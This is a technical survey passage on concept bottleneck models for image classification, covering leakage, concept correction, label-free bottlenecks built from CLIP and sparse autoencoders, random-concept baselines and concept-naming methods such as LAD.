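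If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, they can overwrite that score and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues call this test-time intervention. They simulated it by replacing predicted concept scores with the recorded true values. Correcting two concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its f had learned from true values.

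Correction was less reliable for joint models. On X-rays, a joint model with a λ of only 0.01 became slightly worse when given the true concepts. On birds, correcting several groups of concepts helped the sequential and independent models but not the joint model, which was the most accurate without corrections. The joint model's f took concept logits, which have no fixed value for "present", so the researchers substituted a high or low value from the training data. A version that took probabilities responded better to corrections but had a higher error without them (22.4% versus 19.9%).

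The bird results are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake. Koh and colleagues also replaced each bird's original concept labels with the majority labels for its species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having them.

### Where faithfulness by construction stops

In a strict concept bottleneck model, the image can affect the label only through the concept scores, so two images with the same scores must get the same label. If f is linear, as in the bird models, a list of each concept's contribution to the logit faithfully explains how the model computed the label from the scores.

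The guarantee doesn't cover whether a score measures the concept it is named after. A score labelled "red eye" may add 2 to the grebe logit without measuring how red the eye is. The step from pixels to scores is an ordinary deep network, as hard to interpret as any other. The second step can also be hard to interpret. The X-ray models, for example, used a three-layer network for f.

### How a score can carry the label

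Western grebes and Laysan albatrosses both have white bellies, so the concept "white belly" can't tell them apart. But suppose g gives it a score of 0.9 for every grebe and 0.8 for every albatross. Both scores mean "present", and a test of concept accuracy would count both as correct. A head can still separate the species perfectly, for example with

grebe logit − albatross logit = 100 × (score − 0.85)

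The difference is 5 for a grebe and −5 for an albatross, which gives the right species a probability of 99.3% in each case. The explanation would read "albatross, because of the white belly", but the belly's colour did not affect the prediction. If an expert sees that the albatross's belly is white and corrects the score to 1, the difference becomes 15 and the model wrongly labels the bird a grebe.

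Joint training favors this kind of code because it reduces the total loss. Lowering an albatross's score from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the usual concept loss, the negative logarithm of the score, by 0.12. With λ at 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, that adds about 0.001 to the total loss. The label loss falls much more, from 0.69 when the model guesses between the two species to 0.007.

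This is leakage, and *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures it for each concept as

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

I is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity contains about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label. If the two species are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. The scores contain all of that information and the true concept contains none, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible value.

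### Evidence of leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee X-ray models with a single concept each. A model that used only its concept should do no better than a predictor given the concept's true value. For one of the ten concepts, that predictor had an error of 0.80 and the independent model 0.79, but the joint model had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The joint model's single concept unit must have carried a great deal of other information about the knee.

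Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that this can happen even with sequential training, where g never sees the labels. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no fours or fives. Both concepts were absent from every image, so their true values couldn't help, yet the model was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do this because the score for "is a 4" reflects how near an image lies to that concept's boundary, which depends on the digit's shape. The example is extreme, because g never saw a four or a five and only had to keep its scores low.

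*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more general test: it shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then fall to chance performance. The paper's own model did, but LF-CBM, which doesn't need human concept labels, still leaked strongly.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, and the model had concepts for only two of them. The true signs of those two numbers alone give an AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third number.

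Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In principle, a unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

They tested this by withholding some properties of the images from the concept list. They measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the units removed, beyond what the true concepts reveal. In pictures of simple objects, the units removed 28% in a concept bottleneck model and 35% in an ordinary network. On birds, they removed 3.8% in both. The units even retained information about properties irrelevant to the label.

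The paper's title fits jointly trained models best. An independent model's scores may contain just as much extra information, but its f was trained on true concept values, so it never learned to use a code such as 0.9 for grebes and 0.8 for albatrosses.

### The right concept from the wrong place

A concept score can be accurate and free of leakage but still come from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for individual concepts and found that "wing pattern" highlighted the entire bird. For "leg colour", none of the three saliency methods they used highlighted the leg. This happened in both independently and jointly trained models. The researchers acknowledge that saliency methods may be poorly suited to this task.

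Majority-vote labels are a good reason to expect the problem anyway, because they give every bird of a species the same concepts, even for parts that the photograph doesn't show. A network can therefore score well by recognizing the species from the whole bird and predicting that species' typical leg colour. Such a network would predict the same colour for an unusual bird or one with a leg hidden.

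In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) build a model that produces a location map for each concept. An image encoder produces a grid of activations, and a small layer turns each cell into one score per concept. An attention step combines these maps with concept scores for the whole image, and a linear classifier predicts the label from the result. The method makes a map for a class by summing the concept maps, weighted by the classifier's weights. An extra term in the loss encourages sparse maps, but training includes no information about where each concept is in the image.

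The researchers tested SL-CBM's maps on photographs in which people had outlined 18 attributes, such as horns and tails, and compared them with Grad-CAM maps for CSS, an earlier bottleneck model based on CLIP. The share of the highlighted area that fell inside the right outline was 45% for SL-CBM and 39% for CSS. But SL-CBM scored slightly lower, at 16.2% compared with 17.1%, on the usual measure of overlap, which also penalizes a map for missing part of the outline. SL-CBM predicted both concepts and classes more accurately than CSS, so the location maps did not reduce accuracy here.

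On birds, correcting concepts reduced errors for SL-CBM but increased them for CSS and for PCBM, which adds a bottleneck to an already trained network. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to SL-CBM's better localization. But SL-CBM also identified 84% of the bird concepts, compared with 59% for CSS and 69% for PCBM, which could explain the difference just as well.

A built-in map can also be unfaithful. The class map sums the concept maps from before the attention step, but the classifier uses the scores from after it, so the map is not guaranteed to sum to the logit.

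### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to stop a head from treating 0.9 and 0.8 differently is to give it only "present" or "absent". Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez compared such hard concepts with the usual soft scores on bird images in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They counted the concepts as correct only if all 112 were right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
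|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The third model almost never gets every concept right but classifies the species as accurately as any other model, which is what leakage would produce. However, getting all 112 concepts right is a demanding test. The joint model of Koh and colleagues got 3.1% wrong, or three to four per bird on average.

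Models with hard concepts were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the best soft model. The autoregressive version recovers most of this loss by predicting concepts one at a time and taking the earlier ones into account, so it can learn that fur and scales don't occur together. Its accuracy rose as simulated experts corrected concepts, while that of the soft joint models fell. However, it took about four and a half hours to train instead of one. The hard models also had a two-layer head and the soft ones a linear head, which may account for some of the difference. Hard concepts don't rule out leakage completely. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a lot about an image.

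When the concept list is incomplete, a side channel that bypasses the named concepts can supply the missing information. This restores accuracy but removes the guarantee that the named concepts account for the label. Koh and colleagues warned that it could also undermine corrections, because the side channel might contain the concept someone is trying to change.

The evidence is mixed on whether correcting the named concepts still works when a model also has unnamed ones. Havasi and colleagues added up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no concepts to their hard model, and corrections stayed effective. Their model can also average over the unnamed concepts and predict from the named ones alone, which shows how much it depends on the unnamed ones. But *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) found that corrections had little effect in models with unnamed continuous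 units. The type of unit probably matters, since continuous units can hold much more information about the named concepts than yes-or-no units can.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead give each concept two vectors, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and mix them according to the predicted probability p:

concept embedding = p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

To correct a concept, a person sets p to 1 or 0. Training does the same to a random quarter of the concepts, so the head learns to handle corrections. On a task with 256 classes of faces and only six concepts, this model was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a network without concepts, and it responded well to corrections.

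The drawback of concept embeddings is more leakage. The network computes both vectors from the image, so even a corrected concept carries other information about the bird. Among birds with white wings, the vectors for "white wings" formed clusters by species. *Measuring What Matters* reports a leakage score of 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.052 for a plain bottleneck model, though from a single training run. ECBM scored near zero in the same comparison even though it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score is not evidence that a model uses its concepts.

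Almudévar and colleagues penalize the extra information directly. For yes-or-no concepts, their penalty pulls a unit towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, so grebes and albatrosses with white bellies should get the same value. On birds, a strong penalty reduced the information about withheld properties from 3.8% to 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. In the pictures of simple objects, it removed all the extra information, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. They argue that this isn't a real loss, because the concepts contained little information about the label and the earlier accuracy came from elsewhere. Their argument holds if the goal is a true explanation, but a hospital would still have to accept more wrong answers or find better concepts.

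### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. It considers leakage benign if the model stays accurate and correcting its concepts still improves it, and says training can encourage this by minimizing the label loss with all concepts corrected. The paper adds that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse the prediction with the true label, since the concepts in such a model fully determine what it predicts, even when they are too few to predict well.

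The case for benign leakage is stronger for people who want to correct a model than for people who want to know its reasons, but it has limits even for correction. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) examine two proposed conditions for benign leakage. The first is that the side channel holds all the label information that the concepts lack, and the second is that information about each concept stays in its own score. They prove that corrections can do any amount of harm even when the second condition holds exactly and the first very nearly holds.

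They also point out that nobody will check hundreds of concepts, so most corrections will be partial. Suppose a head subtracts the score for "hooked beak" from the score for "long neck", and the model wrongly gives both a 0 when both should be 1. The errors cancel, so the output is correctly 0. Correcting only the neck changes the output to 1. Training with all concepts corrected doesn't reliably prevent this, because it leaves out cases where only some are corrected. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty for any increase in the loss as corrections accumulate. Training with both full corrections and this penalty made partial corrections harmful much less often, and made the harm much smaller, with little change in accuracy.

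## Can a concept bottleneck be built without labelling concepts?

Most of the concept bottleneck models in the previous section were trained on concept labels provided by people, which few image collections have. Since 2022, researchers have built bottlenecks on top of already trained networks, taking the concepts from other datasets, language models or the network itself. These models are often nearly as accurate as the original network. But a bottleneck of random numbers can be nearly as accurate too, so accuracy doesn't show that the concept scores mean what their names suggest.

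### A new head on a frozen encoder

Most of these methods share one design. They freeze the encoder f and replace the head with two linear layers:

activation: a = f(x)

concept scores: c = Wa

logits: S = Vc + b

Each row of W turns the activation into a score for one concept. V holds the weights from concepts to classes, and learning them requires only class labels. A penalty on large weights sets most of them to zero, so each class depends on relatively few concepts. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain W.

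In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) represented each concept with a concept activation vector learned from 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. These images can come from a different dataset. To classify images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used 170 concepts from Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, textures and scenes. The bottleneck reduced accuracy from 88.8% to 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.1% to 52.0% on CIFAR-100. On one set of skin lesion images, a bottleneck with eight medical concepts had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. The researchers say the bottleneck also matched the original on a second set, but its AUC there was 0.736, compared with 0.821.

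If the frozen network is CLIP's image encoder, the method needs no example images, because CLIP's text vector for "stripes" can serve as the row for stripes. Accuracy rose to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on CIFAR-100 with phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". CLIP is less reliable for specialist concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for in melanoma.

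Yuksekgonul and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy that was still missing by adding a linear function of the whole activation to the logits. They report that this term changes the prediction only when the concepts give the wrong answer. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes weaker adherence to the bottleneck as a drawback of adding the term.

### Concepts listed by a language model

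Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a method that works with any image classifier and needs no example images of the concepts. They asked GPT-3 for the features that best identify each class, the things people commonly see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then filtered out long phrases, near-duplicates, phrases that CLIP rarely matched to the training images, and phrases too close to a class name, since "grebe" would not explain the label "western grebe".

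CLIP then scores every training image against every remaining phrase. These scores are surrogate labels, produced by a model instead of a person. Training adjusts each row of W so that its scores rise and fall across the images as CLIP's do. It standardizes and cubes both sets of scores before comparing them, so a score 3 standard deviations above average becomes 27, while a score 1 standard deviation above average stays at 1. The match therefore depends mostly on images that show the concept strongly. After training, the method drops any concept whose scores match CLIP's poorly.

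A language model's list of concepts can include things that no photograph shows, such as "loud music". *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) therefore passes the list to Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. A concept counts as present in a photograph if the detector draws a box with enough confidence, and the method discards concepts that never get one. The detector checks for each concept only in photographs of the classes for which the language model listed it.

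Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether a short list of concepts can explain a prediction. When they kept only the five largest weights for each class on the bird photographs, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed, so a chart of its top five concepts would leave out much of what determined the label. They had trained VLG-CBM to use about five concepts per class, and only 0.12% of its predictions changed.

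### Concepts taken from the network

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) distinguishes top-down methods, which start from a list of concepts, from bottom-up methods, which draw concepts from visual content. A list written in advance may contain concepts that the network doesn't represent and omit others that it relies on.

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, avoid the list by factorizing the network's activations, much as CRAFT does, and using the resulting directions as the rows of W. They also found that sparse weights had not made the label-free model's explanations short. Each class used few concepts, but the classes together used an average of 4,238 of the 4,521 concepts for each ImageNet photograph. Their method, UCBM, therefore adds a gate:

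gated score = max(0, score − learned threshold)

With the gate and random omission of concepts during training, UCBM used 21 of its 3,000 concepts per photograph. Its accuracy was 79.0% instead of 79.6%. Its concepts have no names until someone looks at the images that activate them and names them.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) automates the naming. Its method, M-CBM, trains a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and shows GPT-4.1 ten images that activate each feature and ten that don't. GPT-4.1 proposes a name, then marks which of about 1,000 images contain the named concept. These marks are the surrogate labels for training W. The researchers treat each name as a hypothesis and train a new unit to match it, although they could have used the autoencoder's features directly as concept scores. Naming and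 labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $44 for 278 bird concepts.

PCBM-ReD, from Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, also starts with a sparse autoencoder, trained on CLIP's image encoder. Language models turn its features into phrases and remove those that describe backgrounds or can't be seen. The method then rebuilds each photograph's vector as a weighted sum of the phrases' text vectors:

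a ≈ w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₘtₘ

Only a few of the weights w are non-zero, and they serve as the concept scores. PCBM-ReD therefore limits how many concepts describe a photograph, whereas most of the other methods limit how many weights each class has. Its average accuracy over 11 datasets was 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the same activations.

One of the top concepts for a correctly classified Tibetan terrier was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". The phrase may have been included in the sum because its vector helped reconstruct the photograph's vector, whether or not the dog had stripes. Gong and colleagues asked 39 volunteers to rate the explanations. The ratings favoured their method, but they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

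Concepts that come from the network have no true labels to check against. *CBM-Bench* instead tests whether the regions a concept highlights look alike across photographs, though a concept can pass this test and still have the wrong name. It reports that sparse autoencoders do comparatively well on the test.

### Accurate, but no longer the same model

The table compares each bottleneck with the original network or, for PCBM-ReD, with a linear classifier on the same CLIP activations. VLG-CBM uses about five concepts per class. For M-CBM, five concepts on average account for 95% of the total size of the contributions to a class's logit.

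| Method | Source of concepts | Birds: original → bottleneck | ImageNet: original → bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | Labelled images | 61.2% → 58.8% | — |
| Label-free CBM | Language model, scored by CLIP | 76.7% → 74.3% | 76.1% → 72.0% |
| VLG-CBM | Language model, found by a detector | 76.7% → 75.8% | 76.1% → 73.2% |
| UCBM | Factorized activations | 76.7% → 74.6% | 80.9% → 79.0% |
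| M-CBM | Sparse autoencoder, named by GPT-4.1 | 76.7% → 73.7% | 76.2% → 72.2% |
| PCBM-ReD | Sparse autoencoder on CLIP | 84.5% → 84.8% | 83.9% → 84.5% |

Only comparisons within a row are reliable. Oikarinen and colleagues say they used the same bird classifier as Yuksekgonul and colleagues, but they report its accuracy as 76.7%, while the earlier paper reports 61.2%.

Every method in the table discards the original head, so its explanations describe a new model that shares an encoder with the old one. On birds, the label-free model's accuracy differs from the original's by 2.4 percentage points, so the two models disagree on at least 2.4% of the photographs. They may disagree on many more, because each can be right where the other is wrong. Even equal accuracy wouldn't show that they give the same answers, let alone for the same reasons. A method can explain the original network's mistakes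 only if it keeps the original classifier.

### Why random concepts can work

Suppose an activation has only two entries, and the original head computes

grebe logit − albatross logit = 3a₁ − a₂

Now choose two directions at random and give them names:

"red eye" score: c₁ = 2a₁ + a₂

"white belly" score: c₂ = a₁ − a₂

The scores have nothing to do with eyes or bellies. But they amount to two equations in two unknowns, so anyone who has the scores can recover the activation:

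a₁ = (c₁ + c₂)/3 and a₂ = (c₁ − 2c₂)/3

Substituting these into the original formula gives

3a₁ − a₂ = ⅔c₁ + 5⁄3c₂

A new head with weights of ⅔ and 5⁄3 therefore reproduces the original difference for every photograph. For the activation (2, 1), the original difference is 5. The random scores are 5 and 1, so their contributions are 3.33 and 1.67, which also add up to 5. The explanation would attribute two-thirds of the decision to a red eye, even though nobody measured that concept.

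The same argument works for any number of entries d, as long as there are at least d random concepts. Srivastava and colleagues proved that with a smaller number k, the expected squared error in reproducing a logit is at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖²

where w is the original list of weights and λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. Each added concept lowers this limit by the same amount, until it reaches zero at k = d.

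*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows that far fewer random concepts may be enough, because a network's activations tend to fill only a small part of the available space. If a₂ were always twice a₁ in the example, c₁ would equal 4a₁, and a single random score would reveal both entries. If the activations lie in a flat m-dimensional space, m random concepts suffice. If they lie on a curved m-dimensional surface, the number needed grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d. Recovering the activations may then require a classifier more flexible than a linear one.

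Their experimental results match the theory. As they added random concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird photographs approached that of the original network. Bottlenecks with real concepts did only slightly better than those with the same number of random ones. This effect is closely related to leakage.

Limiting the number of concepts per class makes it harder for a random layer to score well, because an exact reconstruction usually needs nearly all of them. Srivastava and colleagues compared methods at five concepts per class. On ImageNet, a random layer fell to 41.5% accuracy, while the label-free model reached 60.3% and VLG-CBM 73.2%. On birds, however, the random layer beat the label-free model, 68.9% to 53.5%. The random layer had 512 directions, and the classifier could apparently find some that helped when choosing five for each species.

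VLG-CBM's results are open to a similar objection. De Santis and colleagues replaced its bird concepts with random words, and the model still came close to the original network's accuracy with only one or two concepts per prediction. This is probably because the detector looks for a concept only in photographs of certain classes. If it looks for "red eye" only in grebe photographs, the concept label is nearly a label for "grebe", whatever the concept is called. When the researchers had the detector look for every concept in every photograph, accuracy dropped substantially. In M-CBM, real concepts did better than random words with three to five concepts per prediction, but the difference nearly vanished with ten or more.

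### Two ways for a name to be wrong

Because accuracy is uninformative, Schmalwasser and colleagues examine the concept layer directly. They call it faithful if its scores match the true concepts in the task's own images. Faithfulness in this sense depends on whether the concept names are right, not on whether the scores account for the logit.

When the concepts come from another dataset, the main danger is that they look different there. A vector learned from photographs of striped fabric may not respond to the stripes on a bird, even though "striped" means the same in both. A theorem from earlier work on transferring models between datasets limits the damage:

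error on the task ≤ error on the concept dataset + ½ × divergence + two further terms

The further terms cover limited sample size and the error of the best single rule for both datasets. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat the sample-size term as constant and the best rule's error as negligible. To estimate the divergence, they train a simple classifier to tell the two datasets apart from the network's activations. If its error rate is ε,

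divergence ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

A classifier that can only guess has an ε of 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0, and one that is always right gives 2. At a divergence of 2, the theorem adds 1 to the error. The error on a yes-or-no concept can't exceed 1, so the theorem then guarantees nothing. The estimate is more useful as a warning. It needs no concept labels for the task, and its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on artificial pictures and above 0.85 on photographs, though the photographs came from only two datasets, the birds and Broden.

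Surrogate labels avoid this shift because they describe the task's own images, but the model that produces them can make the same mistake again and again. Suppose it reports "boat" whenever it sees water. A linear concept layer trained on its labels is still the best one for the true labels if, for every entry of the activation,

average of (surrogate label − true label) × entry = 0

Suppose one entry is 1 when water is visible and 0 otherwise, and 10% of the images show water without a boat. The average for that entry is then 0.1, and training causes the layer to raise the "boat" score when water is visible.

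Random mistakes do much less harm. If someone flips a quarter of the labels at random, the average label falls from 1 to 0.75 for images with the concept and rises from 0 to 0.25 for images without it. Strictly, this doesn't satisfy the condition either, because the errors always pull the average towards 0.5. But they mainly move the scores closer to 0.5, and images with and without the concept stay on the correct sides of it.

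Surrogate labels can be inaccurate on real photographs. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that CLIP's scores for 312 bird concepts were 24% accurate, in a model that identified the correct species 76% of the time.

### A test with known concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested both causes of failure on artificial pictures of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. The task was to sort pictures of single objects into 36 classes, so guessing gives about 3% accuracy. They used each concept layer with two classifiers. One was trained on the layer's scores, as usual, and the other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. If each score measures the concept it is named after, the correct rule should work.

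| Source of concept labels | Concepts right | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all show the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
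| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (another image and text model) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, so problems could not be detected from its accuracy. With concepts learned from abstract patterns, the correct rule was only 21% accurate, although the layer had been 98% accurate on the patterns themselves. Random errors in a quarter of the labels did little harm, as expected.

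With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule did hardly better than guessing, even though 85% of the concept predictions were right. The researchers noticed that the detector often missed concepts that were present. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any given picture, and a layer that nearly always predicts "absent" can score well on concept accuracy. The pictures were plain shapes on white backgrounds, very unlike the photographs Grounding DINO was trained on, so the 4% is not an estimate of how VLG-CBM would do on birds. For the first 50 bird concepts, the errors of all three labelling models correlated with the network's activations, which suggests that systematic mistakes also occur on photographs. But the researchers applied the correct rule only to the artificial shapes.

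Two of their other measures are less reliable. One compares the direction learned for each concept with the direction learned from true labels. The layer trained with random errors had a cosine similarity of only 0.02 despite getting 98% of the concepts right, so very different directions can evidently detect a concept equally well. The other measure ranks labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO ranked best because it had the lowest correlation, at 0.142 compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, yet it did far worse than either with the correct rule. Calculating this correlation also requires true concept labels for at least a sample of the task's images, which these methods were designed to do without.

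## Can a network be described in words without changing it?

A hospital that wants to know why its classifier missed a tumour needs an architecture-preserving method, which explains the model in use without retraining it or replacing any of its layers. A bottleneck model with a different head is a different model, so it won't show why the classifier missed the tumour. Several architecture-preserving methods attach words to the activations of a frozen model, but a word can be wrong, or can correctly name something that had no effect on the output.

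### Naming one unit at a time

The earliest of these methods give each unit its own descriptor. According to Akash and colleagues, they differ mainly in where the words come from. Network Dissection (2017) uses photographs in which people have outlined concepts. It compares the area where a unit is active with each outline and chooses the concept that overlaps most. For example, if a unit is active in 40 cells of a grid, the outline of an eye covers 50, and they share 30, the two areas together cover 60 cells and the overlap is 30 out of 60, or 50%. MILAN (2022) and CLIP-Dissect (2023) describe the image regions that activate a unit most, and they can use words outside a fixed list. MILAN needs a trained text generator to do this, while CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP.

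An accurate name for a unit doesn't show that the unit affects the output. Suppose one unit in the last hidden layer responds to red eyes and another to water. In a photograph of a grebe, the "red eye" unit has an activation of 5 but a weight of 0 for the grebe logit, so it contributes nothing. The "water" unit has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3. It is true that the network detects a red eye, but that doesn't explain why it chose the label. The weight is enough to show whether a unit in this layer can affect the logit directly, but testing a unit in an earlier layer requires changing its activation and measuring the effect on the logit.

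Naming units one at a time can also miss concepts that the network represents as a combination of units, which is why TCAV and CRAFT use directions in the network's activation space instead.

### Choosing the words first

CRAFT first finds its directions, and a person then names them. In July 2026, Akash and colleagues reversed this order with Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD).

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, proposes 25 phrases of two or three words for each class, such as "pointy ears" for "cat". Filters remove the class name, vague words and near-duplicates.
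2. For each photograph of the class, LAD draws a small red circle at each position of a grid, usually 7 × 7, and CLIP scores all 49 versions against every phrase. The scores for one phrase form a coarse map of where it applies. These maps become the columns of a matrix S.
3. The classifier's encoder turns the same photographs into activations A, with one row per position. LAD keeps S fixed and looks for a matrix W, with no negative entries, such that A ≈ SWᵀ. Each column of W is the direction for one phrase in the classifier's own activations.
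4. For a new photograph, LAD keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative concept strengths that best reproduce the activations. CLIP plays no part in this step.

Suppose each activation has two entries and the phrases are "red eye" and "white neck". At the grebe's head, CLIP scores the phrases 0.3 and 0.2, and the activation is (3, 2). At the neck, the scores are 0.2 and 0.3, and the activation is (2, 3). The fit assigns the direction (10, 0) to "red eye" and (0, 10) to "white neck", because 0.3 × (10, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 10) = (3, 2) and 0.2 × (10, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 10) = (2, 3). In a new photograph, a position with the activation (4, 1) gets a strength of 0.4 for "red eye" and 0.1 for "white neck".

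Akash and colleagues compared LAD with FACE, CRAFT and ICE by inserting and deleting concepts. A higher score is better on both tests, because the deletion score here measures how much the prediction degrades.

| Classifier | LAD, insertion | FACE, insertion | LAD, deletion | FACE, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (500 classes) | 0.973 | 0.952 | 0.902 | 0.939 |
| Scenes (364 classes) | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.919 |
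| Eye disease | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.863 |
| Skin lesions | 0.980 | 0.790 | 0.418 | 0.254 |

FACE trains its directions to preserve the classifier's predictions, so it can include directions that no phrase describes. This may be why it does better on deletion for ordinary photographs. The comparison also depends on the network. On ImageNet, FACE led by 0.961 to 0.867 on deletion for ResNeXt-50, and LAD led by 0.946 to 0.781 for MobileNetV3, a small network. LAD is therefore about as good as FACE on these tests, and it also names its directions.

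### Are LAD's names right, and do its numbers explain the label?

The scores in the table don't depend on the words, so shuffling the 25 phrases after the fit would not change any of them. CLIP often scores concepts wrongly. If its map for "red eye" followed the beak, LAD would learn the beak's direction, label it "red eye" and do just as well on both tests.

The evidence for the names is mostly example pictures. "Maple neck" repeatedly fell on the guitar's neck across photographs, while the location of FACE's leading factor varied. The skin lesion results were less reassuring because most of the concepts fell on the lesion's border and the surrounding skin rather than the interior, which matters more to dermatologists. The researchers think this explains the low deletion score, because removing concepts at the border leaves the evidence inside intact.

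Akash and colleagues also argue that the words help find directions that matter. When they let the method learn S along with W, deletion on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507 and insertion from 0.973 to 0.942. This shows that fixing S helped, but it doesn't show that the meaning of the phrases was the reason. A better control would keep the maps fixed but make them from random phrases. This control is important because random concepts have succeeded in bottleneck models. FACE scored 0.939 on deletion without any words, so a high deletion score doesn't require language.

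For each photograph, LAD lists its concepts with a percentage beside each one:

share of concept k = ‖ŝₖ‖ × ‖wₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖ŝⱼ‖ × ‖wⱼ‖

Here ŝₖ holds the strengths of concept k at every position, and wₖ is its direction. The formula gives the concept's share of the reconstructed activation, not of the logit. Suppose "water" has the direction (10, 0) and "red eye" has (0, 1), each with a strength of 1. Water's share is 10/11, or 91%. But if the head multiplies the two entries by 0 and 5 and adds the results, the logit is 5, all from the red eye. A user who read the 91% as water's importance would wrongly conclude that water contributed most to the logit.

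A better number would be each concept's contribution to the class's logit, which is easy to compute. The classifiers in these tests average their activations over the grid and apply a linear head, so concept k contributes its average strength times the dot product of wₖ with the class's weights. That gives 0 for water and 5 for the red eye. The contributions plus the head's constant add up to the logit of the reconstruction.

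Without such contributions, the evidence that LAD's concepts matter comes from insertion and deletion, and deleting a concept can produce an activation unlike any from a real photograph. Increasing the number of phrases from 10 to 100 raised the deletion score from 0.860 to 0.956, but few people would read a list that long.

LAD doesn't yet work on vision transformers. In the one Akash and colleagues tested, the head read the classification token, but LAD changed only the patch vectors. Deleting concepts therefore had almost no effect, and the deletion score was 0.02. The insertion score of 0.98 probably isn't evidence that LAD works either, since the output could hardly have changed. The maps were also poor. The one for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the one for "cold blooded", which a photograph can't show, covered the rock and water around a crocodile.

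### Adding names to a saliency map

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a saliency map and divides it among named concepts. A language model again proposes phrases for each class, and the tool Grounded SAM outlines whatever each phrase describes. ConEx keeps a phrase only if the tool finds what it describes in at least 15% of the class's photographs and the outlines overlap enough with the object. This left 348 concepts for the bird species and 3,602 for ImageNet.

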